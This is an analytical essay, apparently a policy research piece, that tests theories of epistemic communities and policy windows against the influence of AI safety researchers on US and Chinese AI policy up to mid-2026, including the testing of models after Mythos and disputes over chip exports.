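Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and four things in common: values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether a claim is true, and a policy project. AI safety researchers clearly share values. They want to prevent a catastrophe, and many chose their careers for that reason.

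Their beliefs about cause and effect overlap less, though most think that AI much smarter than people would be hard to control and that automated research could speed up progress. They disagree about dates and, more importantly here, about what policies would do. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought an American lead would allow time for safety work, but Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote a story in which American leaders have a lead and refuse to stop.

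The researchers do share standards for judging claims, though many outsiders don't accept them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how they built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Shazeda Ahmed, whom Tech Policy Press interviewed in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* about a journal issue on the field, studied this culture with several co-authors. They concluded that its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold several overlapping groups together as one community. Haas requires only that members agree on how to test a claim, so the field's separateness helps it meet his definition. But that separateness also makes the field's expertise harder for officials to recognise. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that most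 AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity.

The policy project is the weakest of the four. People in the field have asked for licences, a government AGI project, a treaty and a slower pace. The head of CeSIA, a think tank that briefs European and international officials, complains in a mid-2026 post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, that industry lobbyists all want less regulation while safety advocates can't agree on what to ask for.

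Haas also suggested a test for telling experts from interest groups. Experts would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about cause and effect, while an interest group would carry on. AI forecasters pass part of this test, because they have publicly moved their dates both later and earlier, which lobbyists rarely do. But a later date doesn't undermine the belief that automated research will accelerate progress, and nobody can test that belief properly until AI does most of the research.

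Officials may also doubt the motives of researchers who work for AI companies. Mai'a Cross points out in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) that experts lose authority with officials if their policy goals seem to come from anything other than their knowledge. Some of Trump's officials suspected Anthropic of using its Mythos model to make friends in government. Kokotajlo told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety were at risk of being "too cozy with AI companies".

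AI safety researchers are a loose epistemic community, because they agree on a danger and on how to argue about it, but much less on what a government should do.

### The strategists who got a treaty

A group can influence policy even when its members disagree. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler traced how American strategists and scientists developed the ideas behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. He found that they were several factions with some common ground against their rivals.

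Most senior officers thought the strategists' reasoning "odd". A country that thinks 100 warheads must reach their targets to deter an attack needs 200 if its rival builds defences that stop half of them, and 1,000 if the defences stop 90%. Defences can therefore lead to more missiles on both sides, and both may be safer if they agree to stay vulnerable. According to Adler, the American government adopted the strategists' theories as the basis for negotiations, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union.

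The nuclear strategists had the same difficulty as AI safety researchers. Nobody had seen a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders had to rely on theories about one. The strategists also had good access to leaders. Jerome Wiesner, for example, sat on the president's science advisory committee. He had earlier directed the staff of a study that convinced him the country could not protect its people in a major nuclear war.

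But the strategists' task was easier in some ways. Everyone knew that nuclear weapons worked. The two governments owned the missiles and could agree to limit them, whereas private companies own the leading AI models. Above all, the strategists agreed on something specific to negotiate. "Pacing the Frontier," which employees signed in 2026, was still asking for the tools that would make an agreement on AI possible.

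Thomas Schelling and others had set out much of the theory of arms control by 1961, and it took about another decade to produce a treaty. If AGI is three years away, AI safety researchers could match the arms controllers, the most successful community in Haas's collection, and still be too late.

### When experts get a hearing

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Haydn Belfield (2020) asked whether circumstances favoured influence by AI experts, using five conditions that Cross had condensed from other scholars' case studies. His "AI community" included more than the safety researchers, and his main examples were campaigns against autonomous weapons and protests by Google employees. But the conditions apply to the safety researchers too.

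| Condition | Belfield's judgement in 2020 | Safety researchers in Washington since then |
|---|---|---|
| Officials are uncertain about an issue that matters politically | Met and likely to last | Met, especially after ChatGPT and Mythos |
| The experts can reach decision-makers | Met and likely to last | Good under Biden, patchier under Trump |
| There is respected data, and the experts' aims suit existing institutions | Mostly met | Met for testing models, but not for slowing AI development |
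| The experts act early, or on technical details | Met, but becoming harder | Met in 2023 and 2024, less so since |
| The experts are credible and more united than their rivals | Mostly met, with unity uncertain | Doubtful |

Belfield expected the experts' window of influence to shrink as AI became less new and more political. He was right that AI would become more political, as David Sacks's attack on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" showed. He also allowed for technical breakthroughs that would keep creating new policy problems, and Mythos was such a breakthrough.

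The condition about data deserves some suspicion, because officials may find a number persuasive whether or not it is good evidence. METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete gave officials a simple trend, which most arguments about superintelligence lack. But AlgorithmWatch warns that precise numbers can hide how little anyone knows about the future, and that their apparent clarity appeals to powerful people.

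The five conditions are also hard to prove wrong, because nobody has worked out how many of them a community needs or which matter most. Cross's own hypothesis, that the most cohesive communities have the most influence, is more useful. If she is right, AI safety researchers should have had the most influence where they agreed, and they did. Nearly all of them wanted the government to test models for dangerous abilities, and both Biden and Trump kept a testing centre. They disagreed about whether to race or slow down, and neither side got much of what it wanted. However, testing costs little and annoys few people, so it might have survived even if they had disagreed about it.

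### Did rivalry with China shut them out?

In *Existential Risk* (2025), a thesis on the United States and China from 2015 to 2024, Daniel Kalish agrees that AI safety researchers have many features of an epistemic community, but argues that great-power competition limited their influence. American officials were receptive under Biden, then returned to deregulation and strategic rivalry, while China's government put ideological conformity and national security first.

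Rivalry with China explains much of what happened in 2025, when the Trump administration told its testing centre to track foreign rivals and resist foreign regulation. But rivalry also helped some of the researchers' ideas. The argument that computing power determines how capable AI becomes reached the White House partly because officials could use it to hold China back. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan backed research on controlling AI because the armed forces need predictable systems. Because of the rivalry, officials seem to have taken up only the ideas that were useful against China.

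Kalish's Chinese case may also be less bleak than his argument suggests. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how Chinese scientists' worries about AI grew from the late 2010s, and how, after Britain's 2023 summit, Chinese experts with international connections set up a body to take part in global discussions of AI safety. They did so despite great-power competition, although safety remained secondary to economic growth.

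Ahmed and her co-authors argue that the community's members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which guarantees it a continuing say. This kind of influence is harder to see than a law. Haas also expected experts who gain positions in a bureaucracy to have lasting influence. Paul Christiano's appointment to the American safety institute and Ben Buchanan's move from CSET to the White House both fit this account. But people with a shared background don't always give the same advice. Buchanan and William Hannas, both of CSET, disagreed about AGI.

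### Waiting for the window

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) puts more weight on timing. Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists about health and transport policy, and concluded that problems, policies and politics develop more or less separately, and that government rarely starts with a problem and then looks for a solution. Officials notice problems, often because of a disaster or a striking number. Specialists work on policies, sometimes for years before anyone wants them. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and who holds which job.

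Major change becomes likely when Kingdon's three streams of problems, policies and politics line up, a moment he called a policy window. Windows usually close quickly because officials lose interest, decide they have dealt with the problem or leave their jobs. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs put time, money or reputation into preparing a solution in advance and attaching it to a problem while the window is open.

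Trump's June 2026 order on testing AI models fits this theory well. The problem came from Mythos. The policy dated from 2023, when witnesses asked the Senate for safety tests, and the Commerce Department already had a centre that ran them. The politics came from Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent, who wanted an early look at such models. Sacks nearly closed the policy window with a phone call. The final order narrowed the policy to little more than hacking, because that was the problem officials had noticed.

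The entrepreneur is harder to identify, but Dario Amodei has the best claim. He had asked for compulsory tests since 2023, gave up sales by holding Mythos back, and took the problem to the White House himself. Anthropic also needed friends there, but that doesn't disqualify him, because Kingdon's entrepreneurs often expect to gain something. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, negotiated with the companies, but that was his job. Brad Carson and others who defended the testing centre in 2025 also deserve some credit for keeping a solution available for a problem they couldn't have foreseen in detail.

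Haas argued that members of an epistemic community are "not merely policy entrepreneurs", because their shared beliefs limit what they will recommend. A policy entrepreneur can change the argument to suit the audience. Gladstone AI's founders look like entrepreneurs by this standard, since the remedy they proposed changed with the administration. But their fears hardly changed, so they could also be experts adapting to what was possible.

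Michael Kuiken of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission tied his proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI to a specific problem, the claim that China was racing to build it. But Congress never had a policy window, a period when political conditions favor adopting a proposal.

The weakness of Kingdon's model is that it can describe almost any decision afterwards. But it does imply that a solution should exist before officials adopt it, and the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model, later in June 2026, fits that badly. Nobody seems to have spent years preparing to use export controls to take an American AI model off the market. Officials were alarmed and used a power they already had.

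### Three rivals

Neither theory shows that AI safety researchers changed officials' minds. Perhaps companies got what they wanted, China hawks used a convenient argument, or officials saw for themselves what AI could do. These explanations overlap, so the useful evidence comes from cases where they predict different outcomes.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't | Cases for it | Cases against it |
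|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers persuaded officials | Officials prepare for dangers nobody has demonstrated yet | Biden's 2024 plan to test whether models can build other dangerous models | Trump's 2025 Action Plan, which never mentions loss of control |
| Companies got what they wanted | Officials give way to sellers even when it helps China | Sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips | The 2022 chip rule, the withdrawal of Fable |
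| China hawks borrowed the argument | Officials repeat the race but drop the date, the mechanism and the safety case | The China commission's 2024 recommendation | The H200 sales, Buchanan's defence of a lead as time for safety |
| The technology persuaded officials | Concern rises and falls with each new model | Relief after GPT-5, alarm after Mythos | The planning for AGI that Congress ordered in 2025 |

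Company interest is hard to test as an explanation because the companies disagree. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China and Anthropic wanted to stop it, so any decision would have pleased some company. The explanation can be tested only if we specify in advance which company should win. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump say that the safety movement promotes rules that will favour Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If policy worked that way, Anthropic should have done well, but it lost the arguments over the H20 and Biden's limits on chip sales, and the government later pulled its newest model. A version in which Nvidia usually wins fits 2025 much better but not 2022, when Biden's officials stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China.

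The role of China hawks best explains how the argument changed on its way to Washington. Haas expected something like this when he wrote that officials sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they already want, and that they can blame the experts if the policy goes wrong. Senator Josh Hawley wanted to separate American supply chains from China's regardless of AI forecasts. Vice President Vance had read AI 2027 and took from it mainly that a pause might help China.

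But the hawks' borrowing was itself a form of influence by the researchers, and not one that most researchers wanted. Eric Schmidt's commission called for a race with China in 2021 but hardly mentioned AGI. When the China commission called for a race to AGI three years later, it was using an idea that AI companies and safety researchers had spent years developing.

Mythos affected officials differently in Europe and Washington, which is evidence against the theory that the technology itself persuades them. The head of CeSIA says the model helped in his meetings with ministers' staff when the subject was hacking, but even then they asked, "isn't it just hype?" In Europe, he says, it mostly strengthened calls for technological independence. The White House, by contrast, had an order ready within weeks. The account of Europe rests on one advocate's impressions.

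The post borrows an explanation from Holly Elmore, founder of the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI. She argues that a warning changes people's minds only if they already believed that such an event would mean danger, can recognise it quickly, and can see an obvious next step. Mythos met all three conditions for American security officials worried about hacking, but it met none as a warning about loss of control, which may be why the June order ignored that danger. Officials responded to the technology through beliefs and institutions they already had.

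The researchers' ideas are easiest to find in technical details, such as computing thresholds, the list of things to test for and the staff who run the tests, so an estimate of their influence based only on speeches would be wrong. Cross's summary of earlier studies would predict this, since it includes the finding that experts have more influence over technical details than over broad political beliefs. Presidents and their advisers decided whether to treat AI as a race, and they had many reasons besides the researchers' ideas.

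### More research or more meetings?

Advocates disagree about what to do next, and each group implicitly relies on a different theory. Researchers who hope that better evidence will persuade officials act like Haas's experts. People who spend their time trying to meet with officials are closer to Kingdon's entrepreneurs. Others have given up on persuading elites first and are trying to change the politics.

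The head of CeSIA thinks AI governance has far too many researchers. He estimates that the American field has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher. He argues that companies and governments already know of many sensible precautions and aren't taking them. He cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who guessed that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. Greenblatt later raised the lower figure to about 19%. The benefit would still be large, but the revision shows how rough such estimates are. The head of CeSIA acknowledges that his own organisation does this kind of advocacy.

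He argues that most officials have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and that one conversation wouldn't be enough. He cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective known ways to change minds, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. As he says, that is a reason to repeat the message, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that meetings are worth the effort.

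His evidence on Congress is encouraging but inconsistent. He counts 40 current members, about 7%, who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. He says the number doubles roughly every five and a half months, but growth from five members to 40 takes only three doublings, or about one a year over nearly three and a half years. He thinks only about three members would push for safety even if it hurt them.

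Dean Ball, the former Trump official, fears that acting too early would lock in bad rules. The researcher Richard Ngo worries instead that raising the alarm without concrete proposals leads people to race or to found new AI companies. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* replies that advocates now have plenty of concrete proposals. Vance's reaction to AI 2027, which recommended neither of its endings, gives Ngo's worry some support. But having a proposal does not ensure that officials will adopt the part that matters, since Aschenbrenner offered quite specific advice and the China commission still recommended only the race.

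Some groups have turned to the public. Donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions, the Inquirer reported, but by 2026 safety groups were paying for YouTube videos and training online influencers. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who runs a research nonprofit, decided there was now plenty of research but too few people to explain it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition to turn people's anxiety into political action.

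A broader coalition could make ignoring the risks politically damaging, which briefings alone have not done. But it would also bring in people who care more about jobs or children than about losing control of AI, and their demands might displace the original one, much as the China hawks' demands did. Almost nobody has systematically studied which arguments move an official from worrying about hacking to worrying about loss of control, so the advocates rely mostly on anecdotes from their own meetings.
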